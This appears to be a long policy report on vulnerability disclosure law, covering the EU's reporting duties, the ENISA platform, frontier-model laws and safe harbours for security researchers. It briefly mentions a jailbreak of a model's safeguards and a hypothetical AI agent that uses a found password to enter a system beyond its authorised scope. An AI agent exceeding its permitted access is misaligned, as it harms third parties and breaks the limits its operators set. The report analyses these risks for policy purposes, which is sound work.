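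Any reporting duty creates some of this problem. The EU's duty is narrower because it covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, but it still gives public bodies details that a finder might have preferred to keep private. How public bodies handle a report matters as much as whether reporting is voluntary.

### Safeguards

Separating the agency that receives vulnerability reports from the one that carries out attacks, as many proposals would, is not enough. China's industry ministry, which receives the reports, is formally separate from the Ministry of State Security, but this achieves little if the security ministry can read them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, so people who report flaws have to trust internal rules. A legal ban on using reported flaws for attack, with a log of everyone who opens a report, is a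 more useful safeguard than separation.

The receiving agency also needs enough staff to do the work without borrowing analysts from the NSA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Trump administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. The PATCH Act, a 2017 bill, would have put the equities process into law and made the homeland security secretary chair of the board. It didn't pass, and the process still rests on a policy that a president can change.

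US policy is already to disclose flaws by default, so the policy's value depends on its exceptions. At present, an agency can buy an exploit under a contract that keeps a dangerous flaw from the review board. Congress could forbid such contracts, although sellers might then charge more or find other customers.

Time limits on keeping flaws secret would have to depend on how quickly others rediscover them. If officials will accept a 10 percent chance that someone else finds a flaw, they can keep it for almost two years at RAND's rate, but for only eight weeks if others find 50 percent of flaws within a year. A sensible rule would set a short initial limit, perhaps 90 days, and require a new vote to extend it. At the 50 percent rate, even that limit leaves about a 16 percent chance that someone else finds the flaw. Keeping fewer flaws would reduce the risk from rediscovery and also from theft,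 which time limits don't prevent and which can expose a whole stock at once, as the Shadow Brokers did.

Audits could show whether the board judges well. Each time the board keeps a flaw, it could record its estimate of the chance that others will find the flaw within a year. An inspector general could compare those estimates with what happened and publish, after a delay, how many flaws the government kept, how long it kept them, and how many of them someone else found in the meantime. If the board had estimated 5 percent and outsiders found 30 percent, Congress would have good reason to shorten the limits. The totals wouldn't reveal any particular flaw, though agencies might reasonably want to publish ranges if the government still holds only a few dozen.

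## The European Union's reporting duties and its 2026 action plan

The European Union's reporting rule falls between that of China, which makes companies report every flaw to a ministry within two days, and that of the United States, which mostly lets companies choose whether to report. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell public authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Flaws that an AI model finds before any attacker does are exempt, so the duty does not cover most of what Project Glasswing has found. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers more of the problem, but most of its new measures are voluntary or still only plans.

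### Two laws and a database

The NIS2 Directive sets security rules for 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and health. Because it is a directive, each member state has to write it into national law. Article 12 requires every member state to name a computer security incident response team as its coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. Someone who reports a vulnerability to a vendor and is ignored can go to this team, anonymously if necessary. By early September, ENISA's list had a contact point for each of the 27 member states, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026).

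The same article requires ENISA to keep a European vulnerability database. Like the CVE catalogue, it covers flaws that are already public. Manufacturers' confidential reports go to a separate platform, and ENISA adds those flaws to the database only after a fix or workaround is available and the manufacturer agrees.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies directly in every member state. It covers "products with digital elements", which means most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Most of its rules start on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026.

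### The reporting deadlines

A manufacturer has to report a flaw once it knows of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in someone's system without permission. Suppose a printer maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October 2026 that attackers are using a flaw in its printers, and releases a patch on 20 October. It must file three reports:

- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday 6 October: an early warning, which lists the member states where it knows the printer is on sale.
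- By 9 a.m. on Thursday 8 October: a fuller notification, with general information about the printer, the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do to protect themselves. The company also states how sensitive it considers the information.
- By 3 November, 14 days after the patch: a final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the fix, and anything the company knows about the attackers.

The printer maker must also inform the affected users. If it takes too long, the national response team may do so instead.

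The same 24- and 72-hour deadlines apply to severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into a company's software updates. The final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

The final report on a flaw is due only after a fix or workaround is available, so a manufacturer that produces neither never has to file one. The response team can ask for progress reports in the meantime. From December 2027 the act will also require manufacturers to deal with flaws effectively throughout a product's support period, which is normally at least five years.

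*CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the reporting duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, although the duty to handle its vulnerabilities ends. If attackers exploit a flaw in a hospital's unsupported printer, the manufacturer may have to report the flaw without having to fix it. The hospital should still get a warning and can disconnect the printer.

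Missing a deadline may not yet lead to a fine under the act. ComplexDiscovery points out that the article on penalties isn't among those that took effect early. On that reading, fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, start only in December 2027. No authority has confirmed this reading. Even then, small companies won't face these fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

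### The platform's first months

A manufacturer files each report once, on ENISA's Single Reporting Platform, and addresses it to the national response team of the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. ENISA normally sees the report at the same time. The national team forwards it to its counterparts in the countries where the product is on sale, and gives regulators the information they need to enforce the act.

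The platform opened on 11 September, the day the duty began. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes a basic first version that works only in English. Companies have to fill in a web form because their own systems can't file reports automatically. A company that picks the wrong country may have to start again.

One avoidable early problem was the platform's 72-hour counter, which set the deadline 48 hours after the early warning, whenever the company had sent it. A company that filed its warning after 4 hours would see a deadline at 52 hours, 20 hours too soon. If the platform is down, ENISA advises manufacturers to wait until it is working again. They can contact their national team directly, but NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that only reports filed through the platform satisfy the legal duty.

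The first version can't take voluntary reports either, even though the act allows anyone to report a flaw to a national team or to ENISA. ComplexDiscovery found that ENISA had asked for this function from the start in its tender for the platform, which was worth up to €11 million over four years. The missing function matters a good deal for flaws found by AI, since nearly all reports of them to authorities would be voluntary. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, ENISA still promised the function for a later phase.

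ENISA doesn't appear to have published how many reports the platform has received. The act requires a report on trends every two years, and the first is due by September 2028. By then several more generations of models will probably have come out. Monthly totals, with the share of flaws that had no fix when the manufacturer reported them, would show much sooner whether the system works, without revealing any particular flaw.

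### Open-source projects and the companies that use them

The two volunteers who maintain the invented image library don't sell it, so they have no duty to report. The act puts lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations such as foundations that support a project over the long term. Under ENISA's reading, stewards' reporting duty starts on 11 December 2027 and covers software they help to develop. Stewards must also have a policy for handling vulnerabilities and cooperate with regulators, but the act exempts them from its fines.

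Article 13(6) will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source component, to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation. ComplexDiscovery's reading of the dates implies that this duty also starts in December 2027.

The duty to share fixes could help volunteers more than any other part of the act, because a company can no longer repair only its own copy and leave the public version unfixed. Maintainers will still have to check what they receive, because AI-written patches often left part of a flaw open in 1Password's tests, and companies don't have to check whether someone else has already reported the same flaw.

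### Three cases under the rules

If a router maker uses an AI model to check its own code and finds a serious flaw that nobody has exploited, it doesn't have to report the flaw to any authority. According to the act's preamble, flaws found through good-faith testing should stay outside the mandatory reporting system. From December 2027 the company will have to deal with the flaw, but reporting it will still be voluntary.

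When an AI company such as Anthropic finds a flaw in somebody else's software, neither the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty nor NIS2 requires it to tell the maintainer, limits how many reports it may send at once, or sets an embargo. European authorities would learn of the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's reports only if someone reported them voluntarily or attackers began exploiting them in a manufacturer's product.

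This exemption is sensible. Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, so a duty to report all of them could bring the authorities roughly 70 times as many reports. It would also put the details of far more unpatched flaws in one place. But the exemption means no public body sees the full backlog, which makes it harder to judge where maintainers need help.

Now suppose criminals use a model to find a flaw in the router and break into a hospital. The router maker's reporting deadlines start when the company learns of reliable evidence of the attack, and the use of AI doesn't change them. The hospital may have its own duties, including breach notification under data-protection law. Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that one incident can start four EU reporting deadlines, and that regulators may compare every later account with the first.

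The router maker's final report has to include what it knows about the attackers, but the act doesn't specifically require it to report whether they used AI. ENISA could therefore receive hundreds of reports without learning how many attacks involved an AI model.

The AI developer might notice the attack before the router maker, because the criminals' requests pass through the developer's servers. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require the developer to warn anyone merely because attackers used its model, though the EU AI Act puts separate duties on some developers. If the developer does tell a national response team, the team must inform the router maker without undue delay.

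It is also unclear whether the reporting duty applies when an AI agent exploits a flaw without being told to. The duty depends on a "malicious actor", and that definition doesn't fit well when a badly configured test lets a model into someone else's system but no person involved meant any harm.

The image library's two volunteer maintainers could face a different problem, duplicate reports, if 200 manufacturers have built the library into their products. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds the flaw before anyone has attacked it will have to tell the maintainers. If all 200 find it with similar tools, the volunteers could receive 200 reports.

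If attackers exploit the flaw in one company's printers, it is less clear who must notify the authorities. Article 14 covers any actively exploited vulnerability "contained in the product", so all 200 manufacturers might have to report. The preamble describes a company establishing that attackers used a flaw in one of its own products, which could mean that only the printer maker must report. ENISA refers manufacturers to non-binding guidance from the Commission. If all 200 companies had to report, each would eventually submit three forms about the same flaw, for a total of 600.

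The reporting rules also don't make the 200 companies release their patches together, and the first patch gives attackers a hint about the other 199 products. Under NIS2, a national coordinator's jobs include helping companies agree on a release date, but it has to find the companies first. The act requires manufacturers to list their products' components but not to publish the lists. A confidential register that coordinators could search would solve this, although it would also be useful to an attacker.

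### A store of unpatched flaws

Security experts objected to the reporting duty while the EU was negotiating the act. They feared that early reports would give many authorities access to unfixed flaws. An intruder who got into the platform could read the reports, and an intelligence service might ask its national response team for a copy.

The final law requires less initially than the Commission's first draft did. *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) would have required manufacturers to give ENISA details of the flaw within 24 hours. Under the final law, they must send a short warning in that time and general information within 72 hours. A full description is due only after a fix or workaround exists.

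The national team that receives a report can also delay forwarding it, on cybersecurity grounds and for no longer than strictly necessary. The act's examples are an ongoing coordinated disclosure and a fix the manufacturer expects to release soon. The team must immediately tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it plans to share the report. If the team learned of the exploited flaw through coordinated disclosure, it may wait until the parties agree to disclosure. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) refers to a further regulation, 2026/881, for the detailed conditions.

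Under these rules ENISA normally still has the manufacturer's report. In particularly exceptional cases the manufacturer can keep the details from ENISA too, by marking at least one of these grounds in its 72-hour notification:

- As far as anyone knows, attackers have exploited the flaw only in the country whose team received the report.
- Sharing the information would probably harm that country's essential interests.
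- Sharing it would create an imminent and high cybersecurity risk.

ENISA then sees only general information about the product and the exploit until the national team releases the rest. If ENISA thinks the flaw threatens the whole EU market, it can recommend wider sharing but can't order it.

By a rough calculation, the platform might hold about 26 to 130 unpatched flaws at any time. VulnCheck counted 1,363 exploited flaws by mid-November 2026, or about 4.3 a day. If manufacturers reported all of them and took an average of 30 days to fix each one, about 4.3 × 30 = 130 would be unpatched at any time. If 80 percent already had a patch or workaround, roughly as in Flashpoint's data, the number would fall to about 26.

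That is far smaller than the store that worries Gold Eagle's critics. Attackers already know about every one of these flaws, though usually only one group does. A leak could turn an attack on a few embassies into attacks on thousands of companies, so even 26 flaws need good protection.

The number of recipients also matters. If each body holding a report had a 1 percent chance a year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leaking it would be 1 − 0.99^28, or about 25 percent, with ENISA and all 27 national teams holding it. With only ENISA and one team, the chance would be about 2 percent. The 1 percent is made up, and a break-in at the shared platform could expose a report however few bodies are meant to see it. But the example shows why the power to delay sharing is valuable.

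ENISA must protect the platform, share details of unpatched flaws only with people who need to know, and tell the Commission and the national teams about any security incident on the platform. National teams and selected manufacturers helped test the platform before launch. The security company AISLE (2026) said in a press release that it had reviewed the platform's code with AI and would keep doing so. The review is a useful precaution, though AISLE has an obvious interest in describing it favourably.

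These measures protect reports better against thieves than against governments. Articles 14 to 17, which set out the reporting system, do not explicitly ban using a report for intelligence or attack. A government that wanted to exploit a flaw abroad could even benefit from the ground about essential interests, if it persuaded the manufacturer to invoke that ground. The EU's platform needs a ban on such use and an access log as much as any national agency does.

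Early sharing still seems worthwhile for flaws under attack. If criminals are breaking into printers in Germany, the Spanish team can tell hospitals to disconnect theirs before the patch arrives. That benefit is much smaller when nobody is exploiting the flaw, which is another reason to keep AI-found flaws out of the mandatory system.

### What the Commission's action plan adds

The plan, published on 7 July 2026 as COM(2026) 577, is a policy paper and creates no legal duties itself. It relies on existing laws, lists some existing EU spending, and promises nine main actions, five of them due in the last quarter of 2026. The table shows how firm its most relevant measures are.

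| Status | Measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Binding under existing law | Manufacturers report exploited flaws | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Binding under existing law | Member states have national disclosure policies, which the Commission wants them to update for AI | No date for the update |
| Funded | €200 million for research and development in AI and cybersecurity | By the end of the current EU budget in 2027 |
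| Funded | Investment in cyber and AI companies, as part of €100 million for defence technology | By the end of 2026 |
| Intention | A pilot campaign to help important open-source projects | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Intention | A "Grand Challenge" on AI-assisted repair | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Intention | A European capacity to evaluate AI models | 2027 |

The plan's blueprint for access to strong models will include contingency steps in case a company or a foreign government cuts off access.

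The open-source campaign is the most promising measure for maintainers. ENISA would identify components that critical infrastructure depends on and match their maintainers with sponsors. A sponsor could be a member state, an infrastructure operator or a manufacturer, and could lend skilled people, AI models or tools. ENISA would also catalogue AI services that help repair open-source software.

This would put help where Glasswing's backlog is. For example, a power company that depends on the image library could lend an engineer to the library's volunteers for two months. But sponsorship is voluntary, and the plan includes no budget for paying maintainers. Popular projects will probably attract sponsors first, while a small library used in thousands of products may attract none. ENISA could correct for this by using its list of critical components to assign public help to projects without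 sponsors.

The Grand Challenge has a similar focus. It is meant to produce an AI system, tested in realistic conditions, that helps security teams through the whole process of repairing a flaw. The European Commission argues that AI finds flaws faster than it helps to fix them, which gives attackers an advantage. This is a better account of the problem than the one behind the US order, which favours detection tools.

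Installing the fixes gets less attention. The Commission calls this the greater challenge and "of utmost urgency", but mostly asks member states to work on it through existing networks. Member states can also use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms, to scan for flaws and get advice on patches. Neither measure gives organisations such as hospitals more staff to install patches.

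### ENISA's warning about capacity

ENISA (2026) published its own non-binding recommendations in July. The agency warned that it, manufacturers and national response teams might need reinforcement to manage a large wave of newly found flaws.

One company told ENISA that its CVE records rose from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. The number then rose to about 500 a day when the company used frontier AI tools. The daily figure probably includes unpublished findings, since the whole CVE programme was publishing only about that many records a day in the autumn. Even so, a few such companies could overwhelm a coordinator if they asked for help with every finding.

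National teams also face more incident reports, because NIS2 covers more organisations than earlier rules did. ENISA worries that several incidents serious enough to require reporting by law could happen at once. It wants governments to decide in advance which to handle first, arrange extra staff, and rehearse. Following this advice would cost much less than building a European frontier model, which the Commission expects to require hundreds of billions of euros.

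ENISA's main concern about patching is that the committees that approve changes to computer systems can't act within minutes, so some providers of critical services may have to let software install patches automatically. ENISA accepts that an automatic update can break a system and cause downtime. If a machine is too old or delicate to patch quickly, a hospital can still isolate it from the network and watch it for signs of intrusion.

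ENISA suggests training defensive AI on data that European authorities hold, such as incident reports, vulnerability disclosures and malware samples, with conditions that include anonymisation, access controls and a clear legal basis. This proposal needs more caution, because removing a company's name doesn't make an unpatched flaw harmless, and a model might reproduce what it learned. Training only on flaws that have had a fix for some time would avoid most of the danger. It would also reassure manufacturers that a confidential report won't end up in a training set while their customers are still exposed.

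## Laws on model developers and on security researchers

The EU's reporting duty for manufacturers begins when an attack occurs. Other laws apply much earlier, requiring companies that train very powerful models to assess whether those models could help with cyberattacks. The European Commission can also restrict a model, while California and New York can only penalise a developer that breaks the rules. Anthropic and several outside groups want the US government to have the power to block dangerous models. None of these laws does much to help security researchers, who still depend mostly on permission from the companies whose systems they test.

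### How a law can measure capability

Lawmakers have mostly used computing power as the trigger, because a developer knows how much it used and an inspector can check. They count it in operations, single calculations such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that California and New York use.

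The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its hacking skill. Critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, feared that its fixed computing threshold would cover routine models and miss smaller ones that became dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Tests measure skill more directly, but a reliable result takes many attempts. Suppose a law covered any model that takes over The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network, in at least half of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent would have about a 37 percent chance of reaching that threshold in 10 attempts, and about a 3 percent chance in 100. At the prices Glasswing members paid, 100 full-length attempts would cost between $250,000 and $1.25 million, which Anthropic can easily afford but a start-up might not be able to.

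A law can also use predicted harm, such as a number of deaths. This measure is the closest to what the public cares about, but it is the hardest to estimate because someone has to forecast what attackers will do.

### The European, Californian and New York laws

The table draws on a comparison by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
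|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Computing power | Over 10^25 operations, with exceptions | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Company size | No minimum | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for most duties | Same as California |
| Cyber risk | Cyber offence | Attacks that a model carries out by itself | Same as California |
| Incident reports go to | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
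| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, for the Commission | No | No |

Of the three laws, only the EU's can follow capability closely. Its test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or add one below it.

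A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way. Before putting a covered model on the EU market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that describes what the model can do and explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. The code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release.

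California and New York rely more on publication. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a report summarising its risk assessments. Developers must follow their own frameworks, and in California they can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This holds them to their commitments, but it also gives them a reason to commit to less.

California's SB 53 defines cyber risk narrowly. It covers a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which excludes attacks where a criminal directs the model step by step. The risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A thousand separate break-ins at hospitals that cost $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none would come near the threshold. The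 European code does not require the model to act alone, so it is a much better fit for the attacks that hospitals face.

All three laws require incident reports mostly when there is harm or a security breach. The European code gives developers 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days to report a serious breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about recent incidents involving its models, but warns that the legal duty to do so has important limits.

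Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. But developers don't need approval before release. Just Security objected in April that neither the Act nor the code specifies how far a company must reduce a risk. The Commission would have to argue in each case how much reduction was required, probably after the model was in use.

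American states have moved away from stronger powers over model developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how later bills dropped SB 1047's requirement for a shutdown mechanism. Lawmakers also removed mandatory outside evaluation from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they became law. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but METR points out that the auditors will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

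AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write today's tests into a statute, but requiring developers to publish information can't by itself stop them from releasing a model.

### Three kinds of disclosure

People use the word disclosure for three different things, and each needs to reach different people.

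| What someone has learned | Example | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| A model has found a flaw in other software | Mythos Preview finds a fault in an image library | The library's maintainers |
| The model itself has a flaw | Amazon's researchers get past Fable 5's safeguards | The model's developer, and others whose models share the weakness |
| A model has gained a dangerous capability | A model takes over a simulated industrial network for the first time | Governments and defenders, who can prepare for attacks |

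Coordinated disclosure works well for the image library but less well for a flaw in a model, which may have no complete fix. A developer can block one trick and leave a similar one open.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems for AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They use "flaw" broadly, for anything that lets a system break a policy on safety or security. Some researchers had found flaws that affected several developers' models and didn't know where to report them. They usually had to fill in a different form for each company, because recipients don't pass reports on by default. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

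Researchers built FLARE-AI, a free reporting form that uses a few early questions to sort a report and can then send it to several developers and coordinators at once. This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but it also gives more people access to a working jailbreak before anyone has blocked it. The person reporting therefore needs to be able to choose the recipients, as FLARE-AI allows.

The June dispute shows what can happen without an agreed channel for raising concerns about a model. Amazon took its concerns about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). After the export order, Anthropic tested whether other models could find the same software flaws. A shared channel could have prompted those tests before the order.

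### The 2024 proposal for reporting capabilities

There is also no settled process for reporting a dangerous capability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed one modelled on the reporting of software flaws. A developer or outside researcher who found such a capability would tell a coordinator inside the US government, who would pass important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare defences before the news became public. In one of the paper's examples, tests before release show that a model is good at cyberattacks, and officials and developers use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar with Glasswing two years later, but chose the defenders itself.

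The weak part of the proposal was its trigger for reporting, which used a definition from President Biden's 2023 order on AI that included "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought such definitions were too vague. Faced with a vague definition, companies might report everything because they fear penalties, or nothing because they are unsure of their legal protection.

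President Trump rescinded the Biden order, which had required developers to report on their largest training runs. In 2026 his administration brought back parts of the order on a voluntary basis. It set up classified tests of models' cyber skills. Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws, not of new model capabilities. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. Officials learn from this notice that a large model exists, but not what it can do.

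A clearer trigger would be a result on a fixed set of tests. For example, a developer might have to report within three days when a model first completes a simulated-network test that no earlier model had completed. Officials would need to keep adding harder tests. Developers would also have to repeat the tests after release, because better tools can draw new abilities out of an existing model, as O'Brien and colleagues note. The European code already expects outside evaluations of the most capable models at least every six months, though several models came out within a six-month span in 2026.

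### Proposals for a power to block models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to support laws based mainly on transparency. In a June essay, he wrote that such laws were not enough and gave Mythos Preview as the clearest evidence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

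A draft bill followed in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed catastrophe, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. An evaluator who found an imminent risk in the first week of a six-week assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it.

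Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, counts five kinds of regulation in it: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

People outside the industry have made similar proposals. Just Security wants a regulator to test models before release and pause any that cross a set threshold of harm. It also suggests licensing the largest training runs. The triggers differ a good deal:

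| Proposed power | Trigger | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Block a release (Anthropic's draft bill) | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Evaluators' forecasts of what attackers or the model could do |
| Block risky training (Amodei) | Signs of danger before the model is finished | Tests on partly trained versions |
| Delay a model's use in AI research (Amodei) | A model much stronger than the last | The same tests on both models |
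| Pause a release (Just Security) | A set threshold of harm | A regulator's own tests |
| License training (Just Security) | Planned computing power | Records from chip makers and cloud companies |

The right-hand column is partly inference, because the proposals leave much of the measurement unspecified. Blocking training is the hardest to justify with evidence, since the regulator must judge a capability that may not exist yet. The delay is easier to justify, provided officials define "much stronger" in advance. The delay would apply to the model's use in research, not its release, but defenders could still make use of the time.

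OpenAI has proposed an evaluator that could not block a model's release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Such an evaluator could still embarrass a careless company, but if the company released the model anyway, defenders would gain only a warning.

One of Congress's drafts, a Senate bill from September, would let Washington block unsafe models, create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The override would be a loss if the federal law covered only imminent catastrophes, because the public would no longer get the reports that SB 53 requires. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues for lighter rules and points out that any bill Congress passes has to survive a presidential veto.

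### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, a charge he had already made against Amodei in August. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt rules that suit the company. The effect on competitors is easier to examine than Anthropic's motives.

Safety rules have fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing a model cost $2 million (an invented figure), that would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 20 percent for one earning $10 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes the same point about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers and security teams that start-ups and open-source developers lack.

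Sacks objected in October that the draft bill's threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This would be a strong objection if the bill used computing power alone, but Anthropic's June framework also required over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic says the bill represents that framework. If the bill kept those conditions, a small start-up that crossed the computing threshold would have no duties until it also met the revenue or spending condition.

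Anthropic would also gain from the bill because the government would have to show an imminent catastrophe to justify an order. It would have struggled to do so for June's order against Fable 5, which rested on one jailbreak. The requirement would protect Anthropic's competitors too.

Outsiders also support a blocking power, which suggests the idea is more than a company's scheme, but they disagree with Anthropic about who should design it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry". The details deserve the most suspicion, especially who sets the thresholds and who pays the evaluators. The draft bill lets developers pay as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator may still want to please the developer in order to be hired again. Officials could instead assign evaluators themselves and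 charge developers for the cost. Illinois already plans to charge large developers part of the cost of administering its law.

### Permission to search for flaws

The university researcher in the invented example tested the image library on a work computer. Nobody else's machine was involved, so hacking laws hardly matter in that case, but they matter a great deal when someone tests a live service, such as a hospital's booking site.

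The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access allowed. Permission from the owner therefore protects a researcher better than good intentions. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, advises companies to give that permission in advance. It includes sample wording for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who meet stated conditions. Under this wording, the company would treat good-faith research that follows its policy as authorised, and would make this known if someone else took the researcher to court.

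The guide asks companies to allow a wide range of tests but limit exploitation to what a researcher needs to confirm a flaw. Companies can prohibit researchers from copying or deleting data, changing the system, or trying to overload it. The guide also advises against blanket secrecy agreements.

The safe harbour protects researchers only if the company chooses to offer it. A hospital can't give permission on behalf of the firm that processes its payments, and its promise doesn't bind prosecutors. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and the department can change it without Congress's approval. An exemption in the Act would last longer and wouldn't depend on each company's choice.

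Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter about motive, because anyone who knowingly gains unauthorised access commits an offence, even if the purpose is to warn the owner. Britain's cybersecurity centre helped write CISA's guide, which recommends a protection that British law leaves to each company. The CyberUp Campaign, a security industry coalition, wants a legal defence that would take account of a researcher's intent and competence, whether the actions were proportionate, and whether the benefits outweighed the harm. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who met certain safeguards.

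A legal defence would help researchers, but they may face an investigation before they can use it. Clear conditions written in advance, such as reporting promptly and taking no more data than necessary, would give them more certainty than a general appeal to the public interest.

### When an AI agent does the searching

Hacking law applies to the person who runs an AI agent, not to the agent. Suppose a researcher has permission to test a hospital's booking site and tells an agent to stay on it, but the agent finds a password and uses it to enter a payment firm's server. For this to be a crime, US law generally requires intentional access, and British law requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised. A researcher who had set sensible limits might have committed no crime, though the payment firm could still sue. A researcher who watched the agent stray and let it continue would be at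 much greater legal risk.

CISA's guide doesn't mention AI agents, and its list of acts that companies may prohibit was plainly written for people. The list includes repeated access, but an agent that sends 20 requests a second makes 72,000 in an hour. An agent that opens one patient's record to confirm a flaw may also send a copy to the AI company whose model it uses. Policies could address this by capping request rates and by requiring technical limits on which machines an agent can reach and human approval for any attempt to exploit a flaw. A person should also confirm each finding, so that a safe harbour for agents doesn't bring maintainers more false reports.

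Laws on model developers can also affect security researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills, four of them already law. None regulates researchers directly or gives them a safe harbour. But Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, infers that a developer with a legal duty to reduce cyber risk has one more reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking, even when the user has permission. Developers were refusing such requests before these bills existed.

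Autonomous agents make the problem worse under laws like SB 53. An agent may run an authorised test without minute-by-minute human supervision, so only the law's very high harm threshold keeps the test outside its definition of catastrophic risk. Connecticut avoids this by defining a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, wording that other states could easily copy.

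The developer still has to know whether a user has permission, and an attacker can lie about it. Anthropic's vetting of security professionals helps established firms more than students or hobbyists. A technical check might help both groups. CISA's guide recommends that websites publish a small machine-readable file with instructions for reporting flaws. If the file also listed which systems people may test and how, an agent could read it before starting, and the model's developer could refuse to help with anything outside the list.

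## Data-protection law and AI-driven attacks

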